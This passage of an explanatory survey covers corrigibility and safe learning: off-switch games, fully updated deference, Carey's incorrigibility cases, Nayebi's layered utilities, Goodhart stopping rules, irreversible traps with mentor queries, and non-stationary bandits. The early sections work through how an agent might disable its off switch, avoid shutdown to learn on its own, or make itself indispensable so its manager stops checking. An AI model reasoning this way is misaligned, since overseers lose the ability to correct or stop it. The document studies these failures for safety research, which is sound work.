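The agent and the user do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. She allows modern code on version 2.0 and stops it on 1.0, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan for both of them, the agent therefore acts without waiting for her half the time, even though she makes no mistakes and they want the same thing.

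Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always wait at no loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that she knows. They also construct cases where giving the human more information, or the agent less, makes the agent defer less. Letting the two exchange limited messages can do the same, although better information or communication never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together. At the help desk, attaching a short summary to each request might improve the results and still make the agent wait less often. These results also assume that waiting carries no penalty, that the game lasts one step and that the human is rational.

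### Fully updated deference

An agent that learns from its manager will also need her less over time. Suppose the help-desk agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that closing the old tickets is right, asks her, and gets her approval. Since she is wrong 5% of the time, her approval raises that probability to about 0.98, which is high enough that the agent should stop waiting for her. If the same question comes up next month, it should close the tickets without asking. Most managers would welcome this, but if the agent is wrong, she can no longer count on being able to stop it.

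Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site, makes the stronger claim that an agent foreseeing this will have a reason to avoid shutdown before it has learned anything. In its example, the agent considers three utility functions equally likely. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third.

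Suppose the best outcome by each function scores 100 by that function and 0 by the other. The agent expects 50 if it guesses which function is right, and gets 50 if it splits its effort evenly. If it lets the programmers shut it down, they will pursue the right goal themselves, but less skilfully, and might achieve 70. Shutdown is therefore better than guessing or splitting. The best option, unless learning lowers the agent's score by more than 30, is to avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, and then achieve 100.

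Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the robot learns about the objective only from the human's decision, and they say that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. At the help desk, waiting for a manager with a 5% error rate is worth 6.35 at the initial probability of 0.7. If the agent could disable the switch and find out for certain what she wants, it would earn 7. It should do so if the two steps together reduced its payoff by less than 0.65. If the manager never made mistakes, the agent would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

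A designer might try to prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn which objective is right. Arbital points out that this would also remove the agent's reason for deferring. The agent lets people shut it down because it expects their behaviour to depend on the right objective, so it can learn about that objective by watching them. If it believed that no observation could settle the question, it would average over the possibilities and behave as though it had a fixed goal.

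Astral Codex Ten published an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute produced the objection. Russell replied that continuing to observe is an action that may use up scarce resources or get in people's way, so an uncertain agent should propose observing and wait, unless it is sure that observing is harmless. He also thought the agent could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He argued that if its final objective were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

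Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. The help-desk agent that was 99% sure its manager wanted closed tickets had already reached that point. He expected that an agent using any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up pursuing something far from human values. An agent with a perfect rule would do what people wanted, but it still wouldn't let them shut it down. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree mainly about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

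Defenders of assistance games also point out that the agent in Arbital's example gives the true objective a probability of zero from the start. An agent that instead considers the true objective possible may be right that shutdown would be bad for people, in which case they should want it to carry on. If it is mistaken, a more capable agent should be less likely to make the same mistake. On this view, the real problems are bad priors and competition that rewards developers more for making agents effective than for making their beliefs accurate.

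People want an off switch partly to protect against a bad prior. Nobody knows how to write a learning procedure that would find the right values, even with unlimited evidence, and corrigibility was supposed to let people manage without one. If uncertainty makes an agent corrigible only when its learning procedure is already right, it doesn't provide that protection. Greater capability won't necessarily help, because the agent's prior partly determines what it counts as a mistake. Uncertainty could still be useful for a time if agents have a lot left to learn, or if research on human values keeps up with their abilities. It seems able to make an agent cautious while it is learning, but not reliable enough to be people's last safeguard.

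### When the prior or the reward model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake in an agent's reward function. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 90% of cases, the agent has the correct reward function and learns from her instructions. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54, so it chooses that action whatever she tells it.

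In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and the risky action is harmful, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since the best possible outcome is worth only 2, the average is negative whatever the human does. Giving the agent the option of shutting down doesn't help. The human's order to shut down may convince the faulty agent that the action has the value it mistakes for 54. But even if the agent thought the action was worth only 2, it would continue, because shutting down is worth 0.

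Carey then tries several remedies. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, the human can begin by ordering the safe action. A working agent obeys and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky action and she shuts it down, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid receiving the shutdown order, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working agent shut down, so it produces nothing. Carey also considers a shutdown reward equal to what the agent expects to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the off switch slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases that reward even slightly.

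Carey says that a wrong prior would cause similar failures. Suppose the manager wants the old tickets answered, but the agent gives that a probability of zero. The agent values closing them at 10 and waiting for the manager at 9.5, because she has a 5% error rate, so it closes them. If she objects, Bayes' rule leaves the probability at zero, and the agent attributes her objection to error. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that people can check, rather than on the entire prior and reward function being right.

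### Deference without objective uncertainty

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds deference into the agent's values. The agent has five separate utility functions, ranked from highest to lowest priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent adds them up with weights far enough apart that waiting outweighs anything it could gain on the task.

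A simplified example leaves out the three in the middle and gives waiting a weight of 100 and the task a weight of 1. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once. If the probability that the old tickets are dead is 0.99 and the error rate is 5%, waiting is worth 100 + 9.4 = 109.4 and acting is worth −100 + 9.7 = −90.3. The agent waits, even though this lowers the expected task score by 0.3, and it would still wait if it were certain that the tickets were dead.

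Nayebi proves that in one round of the off-switch game, an agent with these utilities will wait whenever it can, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, and pursue the task only within those limits. This holds regardless of what each side knows, and even if the human makes mistakes. If the agent has learned the utilities slightly wrong or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation has an upper limit that depends on the size of those errors. Nayebi gives a similar guarantee for tasks with many steps and for agents that create other agents.

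The guarantee concerns control, and Nayebi shows that an agent can satisfy it and still do more harm than good. To prove that the human benefits on average, he must assume that she stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average. The design could also take a lot of her time. If the help-desk agent had to wait for the manager before each of its 100 steps, she might as well do much of the work herself. A wrong prior about her wishes can't make this agent bypass her, but the agent could still do so if it has learned badly what counts as waiting. For example, it might count an email she never reads as a proposal. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining difficulty is training the utilities on data that cover enough situations.

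More recent work keeps the uncertainty about the objective but tries to resolve it faster. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The person and robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape she wants.

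Suppose she wants both blocks at the side, but the robot gives that shape a probability of only 0.2. She places her block at the side. An ordinary learning robot assumes that she builds as though she were alone. Someone building the other shape might also start at the side, so the robot raises the probability of her shape only to one third and puts its own block on top. Starting with the top block would also lead to the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the shape she wants is below one third, nothing she does can get her that shape.

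Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that the person chooses her actions partly to inform it. If she wanted the other shape, she would do better to start on top, because that would make her goal clear, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that she wants the first shape. In games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, they prove that this reasoning achieves the best possible result for any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. The method lets people steer the robot, but it doesn't deal with shutdown.

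The proof assumes that the goal is on the robot's list and that the person is almost perfectly rational and signals in the way the robot expects. Someone who wanted the other shape but happened to start at the side, without thinking about the robot, would get the wrong shape.

Whichever design people choose, they also have to be willing to use the off switch. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) builds on Omohundro's argument that a human veto is an obstacle to any agent that considers its goal settled. A goal of promoting human welfare would stop the agent from killing the people who hold the veto, but not from making sure they never use it. Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of 10,000 customers and one manager. Any harm to the manager from losing control would barely affect that total, so the agent could make itself indispensable or influence her until she stopped checking its work.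 Nayebi's requirement of truthfulness would stop it from deceiving her, but not from becoming too useful to switch off.

Clark's argument shows only the direction of the incentive, and it assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. It also doesn't apply to an agent that expects oversight to correct its mistakes, which for Clark include mistakes in carrying out the goal as well as mistakes about what the goal is. So even an agent certain of its objective can have a reason to keep its off switch. The help-desk agent might know that the manager wants problems solved but not know that its latest fix deletes customers' files. If the manager is likely to notice this before the agent does, the agent will solve more problems by leaving her able to stop it.

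## When continuing can do harm through poor measures or irreversible mistakes

An agent can do harm by continuing its assigned task, even when nobody has told it to stop. Its measure of success may stop matching what its principal wants, or it may take an action that nobody can undo. Harm from a poor measure usually builds gradually, which leaves time to notice and correct it. The agent has to avoid even one irreversible mistake, because there may be nothing left to correct afterward.

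### How a useful measure stops being useful

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more usually score higher, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their scores without teaching them anything. If the law holds for a learning agent, pursuing a proxy will at first improve the true reward and then, past some point, reduce it.

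The backlog example has no such turning point because, from the first step, fast work hurts a manager who wants problems solved. Most proxies, though, are useful for a while. Suppose instead that the agent has eight hours a day for routine and difficult tickets and begins by spending one hour on each kind. An hour on routine tickets adds 3 to the count and is worth 1 to the manager. An hour on difficult tickets adds 1 to the count and is worth 2 to the manager.

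| | Routine hours | Difficult hours | Count | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Day full | 5.5 | 2.5 | 19 | 10.5 |
| Highest count | 8 | 0 | 24 | 8 |

The agent changes its schedule in whichever direction raises the count fastest, so it adds three routine hours for every difficult one. While it has idle time, both kinds of work benefit the manager. Once the day is full, the agent can raise the count only by moving hours from difficult tickets to routine ones. Each hour it moves adds 2 to the count and reduces the manager's benefit by 1. Because the count keeps rising, the agent can't tell from it that the changes have started to harm her.

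### The angle between the proxy and the true reward

Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so a reward function defines a direction, and policies further in that direction score higher. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces.

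The working day is a simplified version in two dimensions. The arrow for the count (the proxy) is (3, 1), the arrow for the manager's values (the true reward) is (1, 2), and the angle between them is 45°. When this angle is below 90° and the agent starts inside the shape, its first improvements to the proxy always raise the true reward too. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. The true reward can fall there only if the angle between the two arrows is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and the line pointing straight out of the face. In the example, that second angle is about 27°, so 45° is large enough for the true reward to fall.

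The account explains why a proxy closer to the true reward is safer and why the danger grows as the agent improves. An improving agent meets more faces, and after each turn it gains less from the proxy.

That slowdown is the basis of a stopping rule. Suppose a designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The agent should stop before the first change of policy for which

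(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

In the example, the arrow's length is √10, or about 3.16. The agent gains 3.16 per unit of distance while it has idle time, but only 1.41 once the day is full. If θ is 45°, the threshold is 2.24, so the agent stops when the day is full, leaving the manager with 10.5. If the designer wrongly sets θ at 20°, the threshold is 1.08, and the agent continues until the manager has only 8.

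Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the true reward lies within θ of the proxy, it never falls before the agent stops. If the optimiser's proxy gains per unit of distance keep shrinking, the stopping point is also the best point on its path under the least favourable true reward within θ of the proxy.

This caution can prevent useful gains. If the manager valued a routine hour at 3 and a difficult hour at 2, her arrow would be only 15° from the proxy's. Filling the day with routine work would raise her total from 21.5 to 24, but an agent that allowed for 45° would give up that gain.

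The researchers tested the problem and the stopping rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent pursued the proxy harder. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. In the randomly generated problems, the typical loss was about 0.1%, but a minority of bad cases raised the average to 10%.

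These figures show that the effect is common in simple settings, but random reward functions are a poor guide to how often it happens with proxies that people choose. The researchers could calculate the angle between the two reward functions because they had created both. A manager would have to estimate it, perhaps by scoring a sample of the agent's work herself. If her estimate is too low, the rule may protect her no better than having no rule.

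A proxy that is nearly right can still do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that receives a large reward, M, for reaching its goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent at an earlier stage that is useful only because it leads to the goal. If M is 1,000 and the agent needs 10,000 steps between successes, pursuing the goal earns 0.1 per step, while staying at the earlier stage earns 50 per step under the proxy and achieves nothing. Similarly, a help-desk agent given a small reward for labelling tickets, which makes them easier to solve, could end up labelling them all day.

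An objective that seems harmless when tested on a weaker agent may cause harm when a more capable one pursues it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine faulty proxies in four environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used the wrong quantity to represent a concept, and some measured the right thing in only part of the environment. With some proxies, behaviour changed suddenly as the models became more capable, and the true reward dropped.

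### Updating an incomplete proxy

A principal can also change the proxy while the agent works. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a principal who cares about several attributes but can include only some of them in the agent's proxy objective. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent can eventually raise the included ones only by taking resources from the others.

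Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers put revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being:

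| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Later | 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first but end up worse off than if they had never switched the system on. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves out something the principal values will eventually make her arbitrarily badly off, however carefully she chose what to include. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition often holds because of diminishing returns, as when extra revenue becomes worth less than the diversity it displaces.

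The result is about an agent that optimises without limit, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins. An agent with a short task might finish while the proxy is still useful.

Regular updates can prevent the decline, but only if the agent avoids needless damage between them. An agent free to do anything that raises the proxy could destroy a vast amount of diversity for a little more revenue. Against such an agent, the principal's best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for the proxy.

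With an efficient agent, the principal should include in the proxy the attributes that currently give her the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the recommendation example, those are revenue and engagement quality. When all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worth improving, and no pair is guaranteed to bring a further gain. Past that point, in the third row of the table, diversity and well-being give more value for the same resources, so the designers should swap them into the proxy. Each choice is guaranteed to help only near the state in which the principal made it, so she has to update the proxy again before the agent has moved far.

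The agent's speed therefore matters as much as its objective. If the help-desk agent can close a month's backlog overnight and the manager reviews its objective on Fridays, the agent may do most of the harm before she sees any of it. The agent also has to let her change the objective, and she has to notice changes in things the objective doesn't measure. The agent could help by reporting which tickets it has neglected as well as how many it has closed.

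Another remedy is to have the agent hold every attribute omitted from the proxy constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, and if the principal also keeps updating which attributes the proxy includes, the process reaches the best possible state. But the agent would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has specified, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

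In their model the principal decides when to update, so it doesn't explain how an agent could tell that an update is due. Karwowski and colleagues briefly explore using their own stopping rule for this. When a further gain in the proxy might reduce the true reward, the agent would collect more information about what its principal wants instead of stopping. This seems a sensible way to combine the two approaches, because asking at that point could recover some of the reward lost by stopping early. At the help desk, the agent would ask the manager about difficult tickets when its day filled up, which is when her answer first affects what it should do.

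### Why regret guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable

All of this helps only if someone can intervene before the damage is done. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments in which a single wrong action is irreversible. In one, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap and earns 0 forever. The other environment is the same with a and b exchanged. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and can find out only by acting.

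Suppose the help-desk agent finds two unlabelled commands in an old ticketing system. One archives the backlog, and the other permanently erases the customer database. If the agent tries the first command, it does perfectly in the world where that command archives the backlog and loses everything in the world where it erases the database. Choosing at random doesn't help. Over T steps, an agent that picks the first command with probability q has an expected regret of about (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so in one of the two worlds the regret grows in proportion to the length of the job.

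In the earlier bandit example, low regret was possible because an agent that sent the worse reply could send the better one next time. Theories of agents whose actions have lasting effects usually also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Some assume that the environment contains no traps. Others divide the agent's operation into episodes and reset the world after each, which is realistic for a video game but not for a customer database.

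A less obvious method is to judge the agent only against what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. An agent that has erased the database then counts as doing well, because no action it has left would give a better result. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by this standard in a general enough range of environments enter every trap they encounter, because they try everything.

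*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the weaker condition that learning needs recoverability. Whatever the agent has done so far, the best it can expect must eventually approach what it could have expected had it acted optimally from the start. Under this condition and a mild one on how the agent discounts the future, an agent that learns to act optimally has regret per step that tends to zero. Without recoverability, an agent can't be sure of both safety and optimality in every environment, because acting optimally in the long run in all of them requires exploring even the traps, in case one contains something valuable.

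An agent can recover from a mistake without being able to return to every state it leaves. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for an agent to converge quickly on the best policy, which is that it can get from any state to the set of states where that policy settles. A help-desk agent that sends a rude reply can't unsend it, but it can apologise and go on to do good work. This guarantee fails when the environment has separate regions and the agent can't cross from a bad one to a good one.

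### Asking a mentor in order to avoid catastrophe

If the agent can't learn about traps by trying them, it has to learn from someone who already knows about them. In Kosoy's setup, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise it delegates.

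If the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret per step and the share of decisions it delegates both tend to zero. An agent that looks about 10,000 steps ahead would delegate roughly 10 times, ignoring constants that grow steeply with the number of hypotheses. The agent can also outperform its advisor. However, the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses and situations, and a help desk never sees exactly the same ticket twice.

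*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removes that restriction and focuses on safety alone. In its model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of getting through the whole job without a catastrophe.

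Multiplying an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step gives its chance of finishing safely, which can be far lower than the average of those chances. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 100 steps has an average payoff of 0.99 but only a 37% chance of finishing safely. An agent that is perfectly safe for 99 steps and certain to cause a catastrophe on the other has the same average payoff but no chance of finishing safely.

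At any step, the agent can query a mentor, who shows it what she would do in that situation. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice you can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of finishing the job safely minus its own. The aim is for this regret to approach zero as the job gets longer, which is much stricter than reducing the average risk per step. Over 10,000 steps, an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 at each step cuts the chance of finishing safely to 37%.

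The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two. They call this assumption local generalisation.

That assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent queries the mentor on a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

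The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and randomly chooses which action is safe in each, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. If a job has a million steps, 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections, and L is 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the agent can only guess in those. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of finishing safely.

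The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern it can learn. Suppose the manager approves every refund below some amount and refuses the rest. The agent doesn't know the amount, but each answer narrows the range, and it soon needs to ask only about refunds close to the limit. Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when catastrophes aren't possible. For some classes, including cut-offs like this one, they also require that situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. Under these conditions, their algorithm's total regret and query rate both tend to zero as the job gets longer.

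The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It queries her at random now and then and updates the weights when it does, which limits how many mistakes it makes. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it also queries her whenever the current situation is too far from any in which it has observed her take the action it is about to take.

### The rule of asking in unfamiliar states

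An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not be much use. For example, a help desk agent could avoid losing files by never answering anyone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world where its actions can permanently change which states it can reach. The paper measures regret by comparing the total rewards the mentor and the agent earn when run separately from the same starting point. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore keeps losing reward for the rest of the job.

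The extended algorithm uses a similar rule. The agent works out what it would do by default, then looks for the nearest state in which it has seen the mentor take that action. If that state is close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what she would do. Suppose the help-desk agent is about to merge two customer accounts. It has seen the manager merge accounts with no payment history, but these two have unpaid invoices. It should ask, even if it has handled hundreds of other tickets about invoices, because it has never seen her merge accounts like these.

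Avoiding catastrophe leads to high reward. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. This includes payoffs under which straying from the mentor's path counts as the catastrophe, so the agent must reach much the same states as the mentor about as often as she does. Over T steps, it loses at most T + 1 times its total regret in the catastrophe model. If that regret is 0.01 over 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most about 100 of a possible 10,000 in reward.

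An overconfident agent may not ask for help if it first weighs the value of an answer against the burden of asking, but the agent that learns from a mentor asks whenever it lacks a precedent. A poor measure of reward can't mislead it either, because it learns from the mentor's actions and ignores measured rewards.

The agent can need a lot of help. The number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, a job of a million steps needs about 32,000 queries when n is 1, or 3% of steps. When n is 10, it needs about 530,000, so the mentor is queried on about half the steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, although starting with recorded examples could reduce the number of queries considerably.

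The agent must also recognise when a state is unfamiliar, and the proof assumes that it measures the distance between states perfectly. In the paper's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of distance should place the two far apart. An agent that compares only sizes would treat the larger spot as familiar and wouldn't ask for help. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem, so this may be the weakest part of the scheme in practice.

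### When the mentor is wrong or missing

Both papers by Plaut and his co-authors guarantee the agent's performance only relative to the mentor's. A mentor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and an agent that does equally well has no regret. Over 10,000 steps, the mentor's chance is close to zero. The guarantee in the catastrophe model is then meaningless, because even an agent that causes a catastrophe on its first step does hardly any worse than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues conclude that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use the system at all.

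A mentor can also be safe but slow or unimaginative, which is less dangerous. Kosoy's agent can outperform such a mentor because it only needs the mentor to rule out traps and occasionally choose well. The agent in the 2025 paper is not guaranteed to outperform its mentor. If the manager always takes three replies to solve a problem that needs one, that agent may learn to do the same.

Her errors can also spread. When the agent asks in an unfamiliar state, it does what she would do and then treats her action as a precedent for similar cases. If she merges two accounts by mistake, the agent may merge others like them without asking. In the off-switch game, an agent that knew her error rate would give her decisions less weight. This agent doesn't discount her decisions, so it remains easy to direct but copies mistakes it might have caught. The proofs also assume she follows one fixed policy,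 so they don't cover a manager who answers the same question differently on different days.

Experiments with mentors are less developed than the theory. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves several discouraging results about agents that explore where mistakes can be permanent. It also reports that an agent with a mentor outperformed others in one such test environment. This result supports the general idea but provides little evidence about how often a person would have to answer questions in a real workplace.

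Without a mentor, the agent again faces the two unlabelled commands. It can still be safe if its designers tell it in advance which actions are dangerous or give it a policy they know is safe. General prior beliefs are less reliable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a bad enough prior can stop an agent from ever exploring, as long as it expects its present course to keep yielding more than some small amount of reward. That agent avoids the traps its prior predicts, but it may also follow a poor course of action for its whole life.

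Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn caution from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning, but their model doesn't include this. Until someone shows that it works, an agent with nobody to ask needs a default action that is known to be safe, and stopping isn't always safe. The help-desk agent can leave a strange ticket open until the manager returns, but a self-driving car that meets something unfamiliar on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane.

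## How often to check again in a changing world

An agent that has found the best way of working still has to decide when to check whether it is still the best. Most of the guarantees so far assume that the rewards never change, in which case the agent can do all its learning at the start. In research on non-stationary bandits, the arms' average rewards can change while the agent works.

### A benchmark that moves

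Suppose the help-desk agent sends reply B to 100 customers with the same complaint. For the first 50, B solves the problem 70% of the time and reply A 50%, but then a software update reverses the two rates. The agent solves 60 complaints on average. Sending A throughout would also have solved 60, so the agent has no regret compared with the best single reply. Switching from B to A at the update would have solved 70, so the agent's regret compared with that strategy is 10.

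Most research on changing rewards measures regret against a "dynamic oracle" that picks the best arm at every step, which is a stricter benchmark than the best single arm. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) connects the two by limiting how often the benchmark can switch arms. A benchmark that can never switch is the best single arm, and one that can switch at every step is the dynamic oracle. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) point out in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* that low regret against the best single arm does not guarantee low regret against the dynamic oracle.

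No agent can keep up with a world that changes completely at every step, so theorists assume a limit on the change. In the abrupt model, the averages stay constant for long periods and jump at unknown moments, and the number of jumps is limited. Besbes and colleagues instead limit the total change. They add up the largest change in any arm's average at each step, and the sum can't exceed a variation budget, V. If B's success rate falls from 70% to 40%, that adds 0.3 to the sum, whether it falls in one step or by 0.1 percentage points a step over 300 steps.

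With K arms, no agent can guarantee regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The proof, for a fixed number of arms, divides the job into periods of L steps. In each period, one randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by about 1/√L, which is too little for the agent to identify it reliably before the period ends. The agent therefore loses about √L per period, or T/√L over the whole job. Shorter periods increase the total loss, but they also use up V, the budget for total change, faster, because T/L changes of size 1/√L add up to T/L^(3/2). Setting this sum equal to V gives L = (T/V)^(2/3) and a loss of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With T = 10,000 and V = 1, the period length and the total loss are both about 464, ignoring constants. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average loss per step doesn't approach zero however long the job runs.

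### Forgetting old evidence

An agent should use everything it has seen if the world is stable, but old results may mislead it if the world is changing. If it discards too many of them, though, its estimates will depend too much on chance.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated an agent that gives all past results equal weight. It uses a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the arm with the highest average so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. Over 10,000 steps, one arm succeeds 50% of the time and another 30%. A third succeeds 40% of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeds 90% of the time. The agent switches to the third arm soon after it improves, because it is still uncertain about that arm, but takes a very long time to switch back after it worsens. After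 2,000 plays at 90%, a plain average needs about 8,000 more at 40% to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 steps remain.

Two remedies did much better in the simulation. Discounting multiplies each past reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step since the reward arrived. A sliding window uses only the most recent τ steps. Garivier and Moulines's formulas give a γ of 0.995 and a window of about 300 steps for a 10,000-step job with four changes and rewards between 0 and 1. At that γ, a reward from 200 steps ago counts for 37% as much as a new one, and a reward from 1,000 steps ago counts for less than 1%.

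Besbes and colleagues' algorithm restarts from scratch at fixed intervals. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove that restarting another algorithm about every K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3) steps achieves the best possible order of regret. With K = 2 arms, T = 10,000 steps and V = 1, that means a restart about every 585 steps. The agent performs worst just after each restart because it has discarded useful evidence along with the outdated evidence.

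### Detecting a change

An agent that forgets on a fixed schedule loses old evidence even when nothing has changed. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such passive methods with active ones, which keep all their evidence until a statistical test finds a change.

An algorithm called M-UCB checks for change by splitting the latest results from one arm into an older and a newer half, and raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than a threshold. Suppose reply B solved 15 of 20 complaints in the older half and 8 of 20 in the newer half. The averages differ by 0.35, so with a threshold of 0.3 the agent discards its history and starts learning again. With the same threshold, a reply whose success rate stayed at 70% would trigger a false alarm in about one test out of 40. Raising the threshold would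 reduce false alarms, but the agent would miss smaller changes.

Another algorithm, CUSUM-UCB, sets a baseline from an arm's first results and raises an alarm when later departures from it add up to more than a threshold. Besson and colleagues' algorithm, GLR-klUCB, tests whether an arm's whole record is better explained by a single average or by one that changed at some point. Its user doesn't have to specify how large a change to look for.

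The methods differ most in what the designer must know. Here M is the number of stable periods, and the rates leave out logarithms and the number of arms:

| Method | What the designer must know | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting or sliding window | T and M | √(MT) |
| Periodic restarts | T and V | V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |
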